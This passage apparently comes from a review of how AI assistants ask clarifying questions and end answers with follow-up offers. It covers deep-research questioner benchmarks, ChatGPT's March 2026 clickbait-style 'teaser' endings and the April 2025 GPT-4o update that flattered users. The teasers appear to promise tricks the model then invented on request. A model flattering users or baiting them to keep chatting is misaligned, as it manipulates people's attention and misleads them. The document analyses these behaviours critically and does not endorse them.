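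If the user asks about the nine strata, the model might reply, "Should the report treat all nine equally or concentrate on the middle class?" If the question's similarity to the hidden wish is 0.85, the reward is $2 \times 0.85 + 1 = 2.7$. Adding a second question to the same message reduces it to 2.2. If the model repeats the question on the next turn, $P$ is 2 and the reward falls to $-3$. Another repetition lowers it to $-7$. The published formula doesn't penalize a first irrelevant question, because the count of earlier ones is still zero.

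IntentRL rewards a question for resembling an item on a list, regardless of the user's reply or the finished report. The measure that Li and colleagues used for chat models instead rewards a question if the reply makes the right answer more likely. IntentRL teaches a model what to ask, but not whether to ask or when to stop, because the conversation runs for a fixed number of rounds, nine in the main tests. Another model then combines the request and the replies into a new, detailed request.

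### Report scores with and without questions

Luo and colleagues compared their questioner with the questioning modules built for OpenAI's and Qwen's research systems, and with other trained questioners, including CollabLLM. The table shows the overall score on the 50 shortened test requests. This score combines comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.

| Research system | No questions | Built-in module | CollabLLM | IntentRL |
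|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.62 | 40.26 | 40.12 | 44.86 |
| Qwen | 39.39 | 40.72 | 41.86 | 43.65 |
| Gemini | 39.41 | not tested | 43.13 | 45.27 |
| Tavily | 39.42 | not tested | 40.39 | 42.14 |

Both built-in modules improved the reports here, OpenAI's by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 1.3. Qwen's module came with its research model, but the researchers reconstructed OpenAI's from GPT-4.1 and the published questioning prompt, so it may differ from the clarification step in ChatGPT.

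The modules helped less consistently on two other benchmarks. On Rigorous Bench, a collection of expert-written tasks, OpenAI's module left report quality almost unchanged (52.8 without it, 52.6 with it). On PDR-Bench, which pairs tasks with user profiles, it raised the personalization score from 5.29 to 5.99. Qwen's module lowered that score from 5.73 to 4.59, and the general quality score from 6.71 to 5.29. Luo and colleagues do not explain the drop.

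They also checked how well the questions matched the hidden wishes. About 11% of the questions from OpenAI's module matched a wish, and together they covered 7% of the wishes. The figures were 9% and 6% for Qwen's module, and 36% and 27% for IntentRL. About six of the nine questions from IntentRL, the trained questioner, therefore matched no wish. The comparison disadvantages the built-in modules, since OpenAI's prompt calls for only three to six questions. A question can also be useful to a real user even if it matches none of the wishes, which were drawn from the original request and its rubric.

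The gain probably came from what the questions uncovered, rather than from giving the research system a longer request. In another test, a questioner trained without the dialogues from the graphs found a hidden wish with only 6% of its questions. Its conversation was also summarized into a new request, but Qwen's reports scored 39.6, almost the same as with no questions.

More rounds uncovered more wishes, but with diminishing returns. Going from three rounds to nine raised the share of wishes covered from 14% to 27% and improved the reports, but with twelve rounds the reports got slightly worse. Nine rounds scored best, but the score does not count the user's time, and a real user might give up well before the ninth question.

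IntentRL's lead also shrank outside DeepResearch Bench. On PDR-Bench it beat CollabLLM by only 0.05 to 0.23 points in personalization, and on Rigorous Bench CollabLLM did slightly better in report quality with two of the four research systems. Since IntentRL had trained on wishes from the other half of DeepResearch Bench, it may partly have learned which criteria tend to appear in that benchmark's rubrics. The 4.6-point lead over OpenAI's module also needs caution, because the largest lead on any of the four component scores is 3.2, and a weighted average with fixed weights can't produce a larger overall lead than that.

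### Whether stronger research systems gain more

Luo and colleagues conclude that research systems with better search and reasoning benefit more from clarification, but their results don't show this. The conclusion is plausible, since a capable system can do more with a precise request. However, OpenAI's system had the lowest score without questions and gained the most from IntentRL, 8.2 points. The other three started within 0.03 points of each other and gained 5.9 (Gemini), 4.3 (Qwen) and 2.7 (Tavily). OpenAI's system also started lowest and gained most on the other two benchmarks.

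A strong system can score low on vague requests by writing a good report on the wrong question. A fair test would measure each system's strength on complete requests and compare that with its gain on vague ones. Luo and colleagues ran a test with the original, complete requests, but they give results for only one research system, which they don't name.

Clarifying a request through the same kind of questioning may also help one research system and hurt another. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) tested their own adaptation of IntentRL with two research systems. With OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model, it raised the personalization score from 3.70 to 4.22. With OAgents, an open-source system, personalization fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.93, and report quality fell from 6.73 to 5.92. The adaptation used a different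 base model from the original IntentRL and asked only 3.4 questions on average, so these results don't directly test the original.

### Questions at three stages of the research

Most deep research products ask their questions at the start. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also allowed questions later. They took the same 100 requests from DeepResearch Bench, each paired with a finished report, and had a model shorten the requests by 10% to 90%. For example, a request for study notes on the Diamond Sutra originally listed work, marriage, parenting and other areas of life, but the shortened version mentioned only "various aspects of life".

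Seven models then did the research in the same open-source workflow, once without questions and once with them. When questions were allowed, a model could use up to one round of questions while planning, three during the research and one before writing the report. In each round, it first decided whether an interruption was worthwhile and, if so, asked one or two questions. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the paired report. The researchers scored the result by its similarity to that report, using four measures of overlap in meaning, and by how well it covered the details of the original request.

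The average of these five measures rose by 6.39 points out of 100 when questions were allowed. The change varied widely between models.

| Model | Score without questions | Gain with questions | Rounds used (of 5) | Added cost per report | Tasks made worse (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | +3.4 | 1.3 | $0.11 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | +5.0 | 1.9 | $1.23 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | +6.4 | 3.4 | $0.36 | 21 |
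| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | +5.3 | 2.7 | $0.04 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | +8.0 | 1.1 | $0.08 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | +5.7 | 3.1 | −$0.01 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | +11.0 | 4.6 | under $0.01 | 6 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored highest on their own, gained the least, and Llama 4 Maverick, which scored lowest, gained the most. This is evidence against the idea that stronger systems benefit more, although a model that already scores well also has less room to improve. More rounds of questions did not reliably lead to larger gains. Grok gained 8 points from about one round, while Qwen gained less from about three. Claude's reports became more than twice as expensive.

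The costs also exclude the user's effort. On the English tasks, replies averaged between 103 and 127 tokens, depending on which model asked the question. That is about the length of a short paragraph, and many people would write less.

Early questions helped most. On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues limited questions to a single stage. One round during planning raised Gemini's score by 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for up to three rounds during research and 0.6 for one round just before writing. For Llama, the gains were 8.8, 4.2 and 1.7. Allowing questions at all three stages gave both models their best average score, but the planning round alone gave Llama about 90% of the full gain. These results support the usual practice of asking before the research starts, although later questions sometimes help too.

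### How a question can make a report worse

Across all models and tasks, questions improved the score in 74.4% of cases and lowered it in 19.9%, with the rest changing by no more than half a point. Some of the improvements and declines could be due to chance, because a research system can write a better or worse report when it runs the same request twice. Feng and colleagues did not measure this variation, which would require comparing two runs without questions.

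Still, a question can do harm in several ways. One is to make the user choose between things they want equally. In their instructions for building the graphs, Luo and colleagues turn a wish for data on both income and financial status into a question about which matters more. A user who picks income may get a report that neglects financial status. Their simulated user avoids this problem because it has to include every detail of the wish in its reply, but a person might pick only one.

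A reply can also redirect the whole search. In an example from Yoon and Lee, a user wants a plan for building a personal brand online. With the original request, OAgents searched for advice on YouTube and Instagram and for American rules on influencer advertising. Once the request included the user's preferences, it searched for picture formats on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and for the network's rules on health content. That is an improvement if the user wants to publish there, but if they had mentioned the network only in passing, the report would miss most of what they needed, much like the report on influencers in Plus AI's test.

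The final rewriting can also cause problems. Yoon and Lee tested Mistral-Interact, an older model that asks questions and then restates the user's goal. OpenAI's research model produced worse reports from these restated requests than from the original ones, with personalization falling from 3.70 to 3.28 and quality from 5.43 to 4.71. The restatement may have lost useful information, or the questions may have been poor. The scores don't show which was the cause, either here or in the drop with Qwen's built-in module.

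*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that following a user's preferences too closely can make research narrow. The paper's research system, SteER, therefore favours varied lines of inquiry and includes one unexpected direction in its proposals. Removing this preference for variety lowered the breadth score from 93.2 to 91.1 and made the reports match the user's interests slightly less well.

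### Deciding whether to interrupt

Unlike IntentRL, SteER weighs every question against the cost of interrupting. As the research branches into subtopics, SteER considers pausing to let the user choose which branches to follow. The cost of a pause is

$$C = C_0\left(1 + \frac{n}{T}\right),$$

where $C_0$ is the basic cost, $n$ is the number of earlier pauses in that line of research, and $T$ is the number of pauses the user will tolerate there. The benefit is the work saved on branches the user would probably drop, minus what those branches would have contributed.

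Suppose $C_0$ is 0.7 and $T$ is 1, and SteER predicts that the user will drop one branch with a cost of 0.9 and a value of 0.1. The benefit of pausing is 0.8, which is more than $C_0$, so it asks. If it has already paused once in that line of research, the cost of pausing is 1.4, so it continues without asking.

Under this rule, each interruption makes the system less likely to interrupt again, but the rule leaves out part of what makes a question useful. SteER uses its own estimates of each branch's value to predict which ones the user will drop. If those estimates are right, it could drop the branches without asking. The main reason to ask is that the user might reveal something the system did not expect, such as a new direction. Users can propose new directions when SteER pauses, but the formula does not count that benefit.

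In tests on 200 requests, SteER's reports covered the simulated user's interests better than its competitors' reports did. SteER scored 85.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model scored 75.7, even though the OpenAI model had a full description of the user and SteER started with only the first sentence of it. With $C_0$ at 0.4 or above, SteER paused fewer than three times per report on average. When Ai and colleagues instead let a language model decide at each point whether to pause, it interrupted far more often.

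Yoon and Lee's questioner, G-STEER (a separate system despite the name), can ask the user a question, look up stored information about them, or stop. During training, each question reduces the reward more than a lookup does. G-STEER asked 4.1 questions per request, versus 12.0 for the strongest competing method, and its requests led to slightly more personalized reports with both research systems. A questioner can evidently learn to ask fewer questions without making the reports worse, at least with simulated users.

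In *Ask or Assume?*, a study of programming tasks, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents together solved 69.4% of tasks with vague instructions, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. They asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A separate clarification step in deep research similarly divides the decision to ask from the research itself.

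### When the user's replies come from the answer key

All the report scores above come from experiments that favour asking. Researchers either removed details from the requests or gave a simulated user preferences that the request did not mention, and the simulated user could supply the missing information when asked. Luo and colleagues found that IntentRL's questions raised the report score by only 1.6 points, from 45.2 to 46.8, on the original DeepResearch Bench requests. The score of 45.2 without questions was about the same as the best score any system achieved on the shortened requests with IntentRL's questions. The benefit for real users depends on how much they leave out, which none of these experiments measured.

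The simulated user's replies also come from the same source as the grades. In IntentRL, a rubric criterion becomes a hidden wish, which the simulated user repeats in full when a question matches it. The final request to the research system includes that wish, and the grader then applies the rubric. A successful question therefore reveals to the system part of what the grader will look for, so the score will probably rise.

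The simulated user in IDRBench makes asking look even better. IDRBench instructs it to guide the researcher towards a report "as similar as possible to the expected report". If a question concerns something minor, it must steer the conversation back to the main focus, so even a poor question can bring a useful answer. IntentRL's simulator is a better test in this respect, because it tells the questioner when a question is irrelevant and reveals nothing else.

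Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user's replies leaked content from the target report. They found little copied wording, and a language model classified only 2% of replies as containing findings that belonged in the report. Giving the simulated user a summary instead of the full report also made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that the gains came from leaked facts. But the replies described the preferences behind one report, and the score measured similarity to that report, so other reasonable answers to the same request would score lower.

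Feng and colleagues also had two people answer Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.3 without questions to 76.8 with human replies and 78.4 with simulated ones. Human replies achieved about three quarters of the simulated gain, which is encouraging, but ten tasks are very few. The paper also doesn't explain what the two people knew about the target reports. If they had read them, their position was much closer to the simulated user's than to that of someone with a question of their own.

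SteER's simulated user likewise follows a list of five to eight points, and the grader checks the report against the same list. A test with twelve graduate students gives some independent support. They compared pairs of finished reports and judged SteER's the better match for the described user in 86 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the competing system. But they judged on behalf of an invented person and answered no questions themselves. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that real users might contradict themselves, give partial answers or quit partway through.

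They also argue that people often find out what they want only as they read, whereas each simulated user starts with a fixed set of wishes.

These problems matter less for comparing questioners that face the same simulated user than for estimating how much questions help. If IntentRL uncovers more hidden wishes than another model, it is probably better at guessing what such a user has left unsaid. But the gains of 3 to 11 points in IDRBench are best read as what questions can achieve when something is missing and the user knows exactly what it is.

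### A better fit is not greater accuracy

Feng and colleagues state that their benchmark does not assess factual accuracy, citations or the quality of sources, so a report can meet all of a user's wishes, score well and still be wrong. If a follow-up question reveals that the user wants a focus on China's middle class, the report will score higher for covering it even if its population figures are false.

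PDR-Bench includes a score for factual reliability, but both teams that used the benchmark left that score out. Luo and colleagues chose the measures most likely to benefit from clarification. Yoon and Lee reasoned that reliability depends mainly on how the research system checks and cites its claims, which their questioner does not change. But the questioner does change what the system searches for, which could raise or lower accuracy. A precise request might lead to more relevant sources, or to an obscure topic with few good ones. A user's reply might also contain a mistaken belief that the system then takes for granted. Ai and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to its user can reinforce the user's existing views.

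The coding study by Edwards and Schuster comes closer to measuring correctness, because it counts solved programming problems instead of rating whether a text fits a set of preferences. It shows that a system designed to ask questions can get more tasks right when the instructions are incomplete. A program is correct if it does what the user wanted, but a research report also makes claims about the world, and the user's answers cannot settle whether those claims are true. To find out whether asking makes reports more accurate, researchers would have to run the same requests with and without follow-up questions, check the claims and citations in the resulting reports, and repeat each run often enough to rule out chance.

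## Tests of follow-up offers in released chat models

People outside OpenAI can't retrain ChatGPT with a different reward, so they have to learn about its follow-up offers from the changes OpenAI makes. One such change came suddenly in March 2026, when many of ChatGPT's closing offers turned into teasers. The teasers had stopped by the middle of the month.

### The teasers of March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. Users soon complained that answers ended like clickbait. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected some of these endings. In one, ChatGPT mentioned three cars that would suit the user even better, without naming them. In another, it mentioned a mistake that about 70% of installers supposedly make, which makes acoustic ceilings useless at exactly 100 Hz.

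Accepting one teaser could lead to another. Večernji list's *Hrvat otkrio neobičnu promjenu na ChatGPT-u* describes a Croatian user who asked for a chicken stew recipe and how long it would keep in the fridge. ChatGPT answered in detail, then offered to share a trick cooks use to make a stew last a day longer. When the user accepted, it offered a way to make the stew taste better that "many people don't know".

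elDiarioAR quotes a user who tested such a promise by repeatedly editing and resending the message asking for the "one trick". The model gave a different answer each time, so it had probably written the promise without any particular fact behind it and made up the content when asked. Another user noticed that in long conversations the teasers promised things they had already discussed with the model.

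In the same weeks, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) praised ChatGPT for no longer ending with questions such as "Would you like to know more about…?". Its writer had returned to ChatGPT after some months away. Both impressions can be right, because many of the new endings began with "If you want, I can…" and contained no question.

Most of the users in elDiarioAR's article blamed GPT-5.3 Instant. TechRadar's writer, who got the heart valve answer, also saw similar endings in almost every response from GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people on X were reporting them from many GPT-5 series models.

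On 16 March, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that it was changing GPT-5.3 Instant to improve the tone of its follow-ups and reduce "teaser-style phrasing". It gave three examples: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The first can also open an ordinary offer, so OpenAI seems to have been aiming at more than teasers. The note doesn't give a cause for the phrasing, mention any other model, or specify whether OpenAI changed the model or its instructions.

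The timing fits the LessWrong author's experience. They could still get a teaser from ChatGPT by asking "How can I rake my yard?" on 16 March, but not on 17 March.

### Eight models without a system prompt

The author, who was about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research but posted in a personal capacity, then tested the models outside the product. They first asked several GPT-5 models the question about raking 450 times with no system prompt, and got no teasers. If the models had produced teasers in 1% of such runs, the chance of seeing none in 450 would have been about 1%.

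Eight models then answered a random selection of requests from Alpaca Eval, a collection of instructions for comparing chat models. Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the 864 answers. None of the answers ended in a teaser, but every model made some ordinary follow-up offers. The last column of the table shows the share of answers left after subtracting the published categories.

| Model | Answers | Ordinary offer | Plain answer or clarifying question | Neither |
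|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% | 2.0% |

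The ordinary offers are good evidence that training has an effect. Without a system prompt, the model receives only the user's request, which typically doesn't ask for a closing offer. If GPT-5.4 mini still ends seven in ten answers with one, the tendency must be in the model itself, unless OpenAI adds hidden instructions to API requests. Fine-tuning is a more likely source than pretraining, because a base model has no settled role in a conversation.

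The differences between developers also suggest that the habit comes from fine-tuning. The two Gemini models made offers at almost the same rate as each other, and so did the three Claude models, as one would expect if each company trains its models in a similar way. OpenAI's models varied much more. The test doesn't show which part of fine-tuning is responsible, though. Developers could have included offers in the example conversations, or raters could have preferred responses that contained them.

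GPT-5.3-chat is probably the API version of GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that most users blamed. It made an offer in 19% of answers in this test, while TechRadar's writer saw one after almost every response in ChatGPT. Something in ChatGPT may therefore have increased ordinary offers as well as adding teasers. But the writer reported an impression rather than a count, and a question about surgery leaves more to explain afterwards than many tasks in a general collection.

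Some of the percentages are rough. The 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from six offers in 33 answers, and the models answered different numbers of requests, so their percentages are not all based on the same set. The figures for Claude may also be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer ordinary offers than GPT-5.3-chat, but the judge gave it a higher average score on the scale from plain answers towards bait. Its unclassified answers must have raised that average, so some of them may have included milder invitations to continue.

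The judge, GPT-5-mini, also wrongly classified three answers as teasers, and the author reclassified them after reading them. The author doesn't describe a similar check on the answers that the judge classified as non-teasers, so the judge may have missed some teasers. But it would have had to miss many to change the result.

For clarifying questions, the bigger problem is that the author counted them together with plain answers, so the table doesn't show how often any of these models asked one. GPT-5.4 mini constantly offers more work, but we can't tell whether it also asks what the user meant.

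### The argument for the system prompt

The author thinks the teasers came from a change to ChatGPT's system prompt, not from reinforcement learning, for three reasons. They never appeared without a system prompt, they seem to have started in several models at the same time, and they stopped quickly in all of them at about the same time. A developer can change one set of instructions for several models in an afternoon, whereas retraining each model would take longer and would be unlikely to finish on the same day.

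The first reason is the strongest, but the author didn't run the same question hundreds of times with ChatGPT's system prompt in place, and reports only that it "frequently" produced a teaser there. Removing the prompt also removed everything else that ChatGPT adds, such as the user's saved preferences and earlier messages. The result is evidence that something in the product was necessary for the teasers, and the system prompt is the obvious candidate.

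The author also doesn't say when they ran the test, which matters because OpenAI sometimes updates a model in ChatGPT and the API together, as it did with GPT-5.2 Instant in February. If it updated GPT-5.3-chat in both on 16 March and the author ran the test afterwards, the model would have produced no teasers even if training had caused them. Such an update can't easily explain the result for the other GPT-5 models, unless OpenAI changed them too. But GPT-5.3-chat is the only model in the table that had been in ChatGPT during the complaints. OpenAI didn't add GPT-5.4 mini until 18 March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was not among the eight models tested.

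The claim that the teasers started everywhere at once is weaker, and the author calls it "pretty speculative". It is based on when people posted complaints on X and which models they mentioned. Post IDs on X encode the time of posting, and they show that three of the four complaints the author links date from 10 to 14 March. The fourth dates from about 8 February, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant. Some users may have seen a milder form of the behaviour a month earlier, or the February post may concern something else. Complaints also spread by imitation, because once a few people have named an irritation, others notice it and post their own examples.

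A quick fix doesn't show what caused the teasers either. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, a fault OpenAI later traced mainly to training. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem within hours, and then restored the older model. It could have suppressed the teasers the same way even if they had come from reinforcement learning.

The system prompt remains the best explanation because it accounts for both the missing teasers and several models changing together. OpenAI's note fits this explanation less well because it describes an update to one model. The company had also labelled a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2's personality as a system prompt update, but it did not use that label in March.

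The author adds that training may have made the teasers "easy to give rise to unexpectedly". This is plausible, because a teaser is an ordinary offer with the useful part left out, and several of these models readily make ordinary offers. Even a harmless instruction such as "suggest an interesting next step" might be enough to turn those offers into teasers. Researchers could test this by giving the same instruction to GPT, Claude and Gemini models. If all of them produced teasers equally often, the cause would be the wording of the prompt, but if only the GPT models did, their training must have made them more prone to it.

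### What developers instruct

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends clarifying questions as a precaution against pursuing the wrong goal. It tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information rule, but it gives no threshold for asking and leaves the model to judge how disruptive a question would be.

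The rule also has low authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a guideline in the February 2025 version, one level below the rule against flattery, which is a user-level rule. In September 2025 OpenAI set out the full order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users who don't want the questions can therefore override the guideline.

The guideline covers clarifying questions and gives no reason to end a finished answer with an offer. A root-level section that OpenAI added in October 2025 is closer to the worry about holding users' attention. It discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. But its examples concern emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, so it hardly applies to an offer that promises a better stew.

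OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published nine days after the teaser fix. The Model Spec cannot show what a model actually does or what its system prompt contains. It also changes over time; OpenAI revised it in August 2026, partly to remove guidance it considered outdated for reasoning models, and announced another version in October.

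System prompts are harder to study, because the release notes usually describe the intended effect of a change without quoting the instruction. The January update was meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. In May 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would use the image generator when a user asked for a picture. These entries show that OpenAI uses instructions to adjust both tone and specific actions, but they don't show that any instruction asked for closing offers. The LessWrong test left out whatever instructions Anthropic and Google use in their own apps, so it can't show whether those instructions ask Claude or Gemini to make such offers.

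9to5Mac (2025) reports that when someone asks whether to end a relationship, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond with prompts for the user to consider rather than a yes or no. This makes the conversation longer, but the stated reason is to make ChatGPT less absolute about a personal decision. A longer conversation therefore does not by itself show that a developer was trying to hold the user's attention.

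Users have tried writing their own rules to stop the offers. TechRadar's writer told ChatGPT not to suggest related topics, further detail or examples unless he asked for them, and to end cleanly after the main information. According to the French version of his article, *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?*, the offers became much less frequent but did not stop. Večernji list recommends a narrower instruction that forbids teaser questions and clickbait at the end of an answer. Asking within the conversation seems to work less well. A user in elDiarioAR's article told ChatGPT to stop and got an effusive apology, then another teaser.

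ChatGPT's mobile app also has a switch labelled "Follow-up suggestions", which the French article recommends turning off. In a different test, TechRadar found that turning off a similar setting had no effect on closing questions. The writer suspected that the setting controlled something else.

These trials show that a sentence or two of instruction can greatly change how often ChatGPT makes offers, which makes it more plausible that a short change to the system prompt could have started the teasers. The tendency to make offers also persisted despite instructions against it, which is consistent with the offers that the models made with no system prompt. But each trial involved one person and nobody counted the offers, and in ChatGPT the user's instruction might also have conflicted with one from OpenAI.

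### Whether the offers serve engagement

Many users explained the teasers more simply, saying that OpenAI wanted them to keep chatting. Before the teasers appeared, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom had made the same charge about AI chatbots' follow-up questions, as had The Atlantic in September 2025. In March 2026, TechRadar's writer was convinced that the teasers were not really there to help him.

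By then OpenAI was also preparing to put advertising in ChatGPT. Some users in elDiarioAR's article guessed that the closing line was a space reserved for an advertisement. Another disagreed and thought OpenAI wanted better engagement figures to show advertisers. The article adds a financial motive, reporting that OpenAI had committed to spend $1.3 trillion on computing up to 2033 while its annual revenue was no more than $25 billion. Its writer sees the teasers as an early sign of what the author Cory Doctorow calls enshittification, in which a platform first serves its users well and later exploits them.

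Večernji list describes the teasers as a deliberate feature but gives no source. It also reports that OpenAI changed its privacy policy so that replies to teasers could help choose advertisements for people on the free plan, but it doesn't quote the policy. If the report is correct, OpenAI would earn something from a reply to a teaser even if the reply never affected training.

OpenAI did not answer when elDiario.es asked about the new endings. However, elDiarioAR quotes the company's statement on advertising, which says that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience before revenue. In August 2025, when it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, OpenAI had said that it measures success by return visits, not by the length of a session.

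OpenAI's behaviour in March gives the denial some support. It acted against the teasers within two weeks of releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. When it launched GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had promised results "with less back and forth", whereas teasers produce more. If OpenAI had planned the teasers as a permanent way to lengthen conversations, it would have had little reason to remove them so soon. But it might have tried them and dropped them because users hated them.

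OpenAI says it measures return visits, which are also a form of engagement, so this measure could still affect whether its models make offers. In Chai Research's experiment, selecting replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations and also brought more users back. A developer who looks only at return visits could still end up favouring closing offers, if people who receive them come back more often. If the offers annoy people enough to leave, the same measure would count against making them.

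The charge combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the offers keep people in the conversation, which the writer's half hour of reading about celebrities illustrates. The second is that OpenAI chose or rewarded the offers for that reason. The coincidence with advertising is weak evidence for the second claim, because OpenAI also released two new models in the same week.

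### User feedback in GPT-4o's training

The best public evidence on what OpenAI rewards comes from a failed update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI described the update as making the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and then published two explanations.

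Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes the longer of the two at length. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It explains that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using this data in training in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

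This evidence shows that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on ordinary users' reactions, and that a modest addition to the reward can noticeably change a model's manner. It doesn't show that the company rewarded longer conversations. A thumbs-up is a single-turn reward because it rates one response. A user who presses the button and leaves rewards the model as much as one who presses it and stays for an hour.

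Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could still affect follow-up offers. A user might press thumbs-up partly because the assistant offered to make a table, or thumbs-down because it tried to entice them with a secret. OpenAI's account is about flattery and doesn't isolate the effect on offers. The April update may be evidence of such an effect, since the word "proactive" fits a model that proposes further work, but OpenAI doesn't connect that change with the ratings.

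After training, ratings also influence which version of a model OpenAI releases. The company compares versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. In April 2025, these tests seemed to show that users liked a new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that it seemed slightly off. Choosing between finished versions this way can favour a habit that no training reward targeted. If one version happens to make more offers and also does better with users, OpenAI may release it without anyone having decided that ChatGPT should make more offers.

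In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction but did not say how it would measure it. It could use subscription renewals, next-day returns or positive survey answers, and these measures could favour different numbers of follow-up questions. OpenAI also does not say in these documents whether its raters have instructions about closing offers, or whether its A/B tests count an accepted offer as a success.

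The training of the model that drew the March complaints is no clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the training data as "diverse datasets", including publicly available information from the internet. The system prompt that ChatGPT used in the second week of March would be more useful. Anyone with that prompt and access to the unchanged models could ask how to rake a yard, repeating the question a few hundred times with the prompt and a few hundred times without it, and compare how often the replies include follow-up offers.

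## What user studies and usage records show

Tests without a system prompt can help show where closing offers come from, but researchers have to observe users to learn whether a system's questions make them better off. Web search offers detailed evidence because Microsoft's Bing has shown clarifying questions above its results.

### Good and poor questions in web search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues recruited 89 people online, who completed 241 search sessions on four tasks. In one task, participants imagined a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and looked for information about the city. Participants bookmarked pages that seemed relevant and afterwards rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other also saw an optional question above the results, with up to five clickable answers.

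Expert annotators wrote the questions at three levels of quality. "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" was a good question, and "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" was a middling one. A poor one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Some participants saw a question at every search, and its quality varied. Others saw questions of only one quality on some searches and no question on the rest.

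| Questions shown | Satisfaction | Session length | Correct pages found | Correct pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 s | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 s | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 56 s | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 s | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| One at every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 109 s | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Participants who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found the most correct pages. When a question appeared at every search, sessions took about 60% longer than with no questions, and participants found somewhat more but were no more satisfied.

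People's satisfaction did not always match how many correct pages they found. Those who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, although they found slightly more correct pages than people who saw no questions. Those who saw only middling questions were almost as satisfied as the most satisfied group, but they found the fewest correct pages.

These differences are uncertain. The published averages suggest that the first four rows cover only about 20 to 40 sessions each, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Zou and colleagues do not mark any difference in satisfaction as statistically significant. The good questions also had an advantage over a real assistant's, because the annotators knew the task when they wrote them and counted a question as good only if it was highly helpful for that task.

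A poor question seemed to lower satisfaction even when a good one followed it. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, compared with 3.33 where it followed another good one. The researchers conclude that a search engine should hide a question if it is unsure of its quality. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), which reports another experiment, also found that good questions helped and poor ones did harm. It found middling questions harmful too, which does not fit the rating of 3.63 in the table.

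### Where clicks and ratings disagree

In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), Zamani, Mitra and colleagues measured how often users clicked a suggested answer on 74.6 million occasions when Bing displayed a clarifying question. Users clicked much more often after "What are you trying to do?" or "Who are you shopping for?" than after "What would you like to know about…?". People who had typed a full question clicked 64% more often than those who had typed other queries. Users of chat assistants often write in sentences, so they may also be relatively willing to answer.

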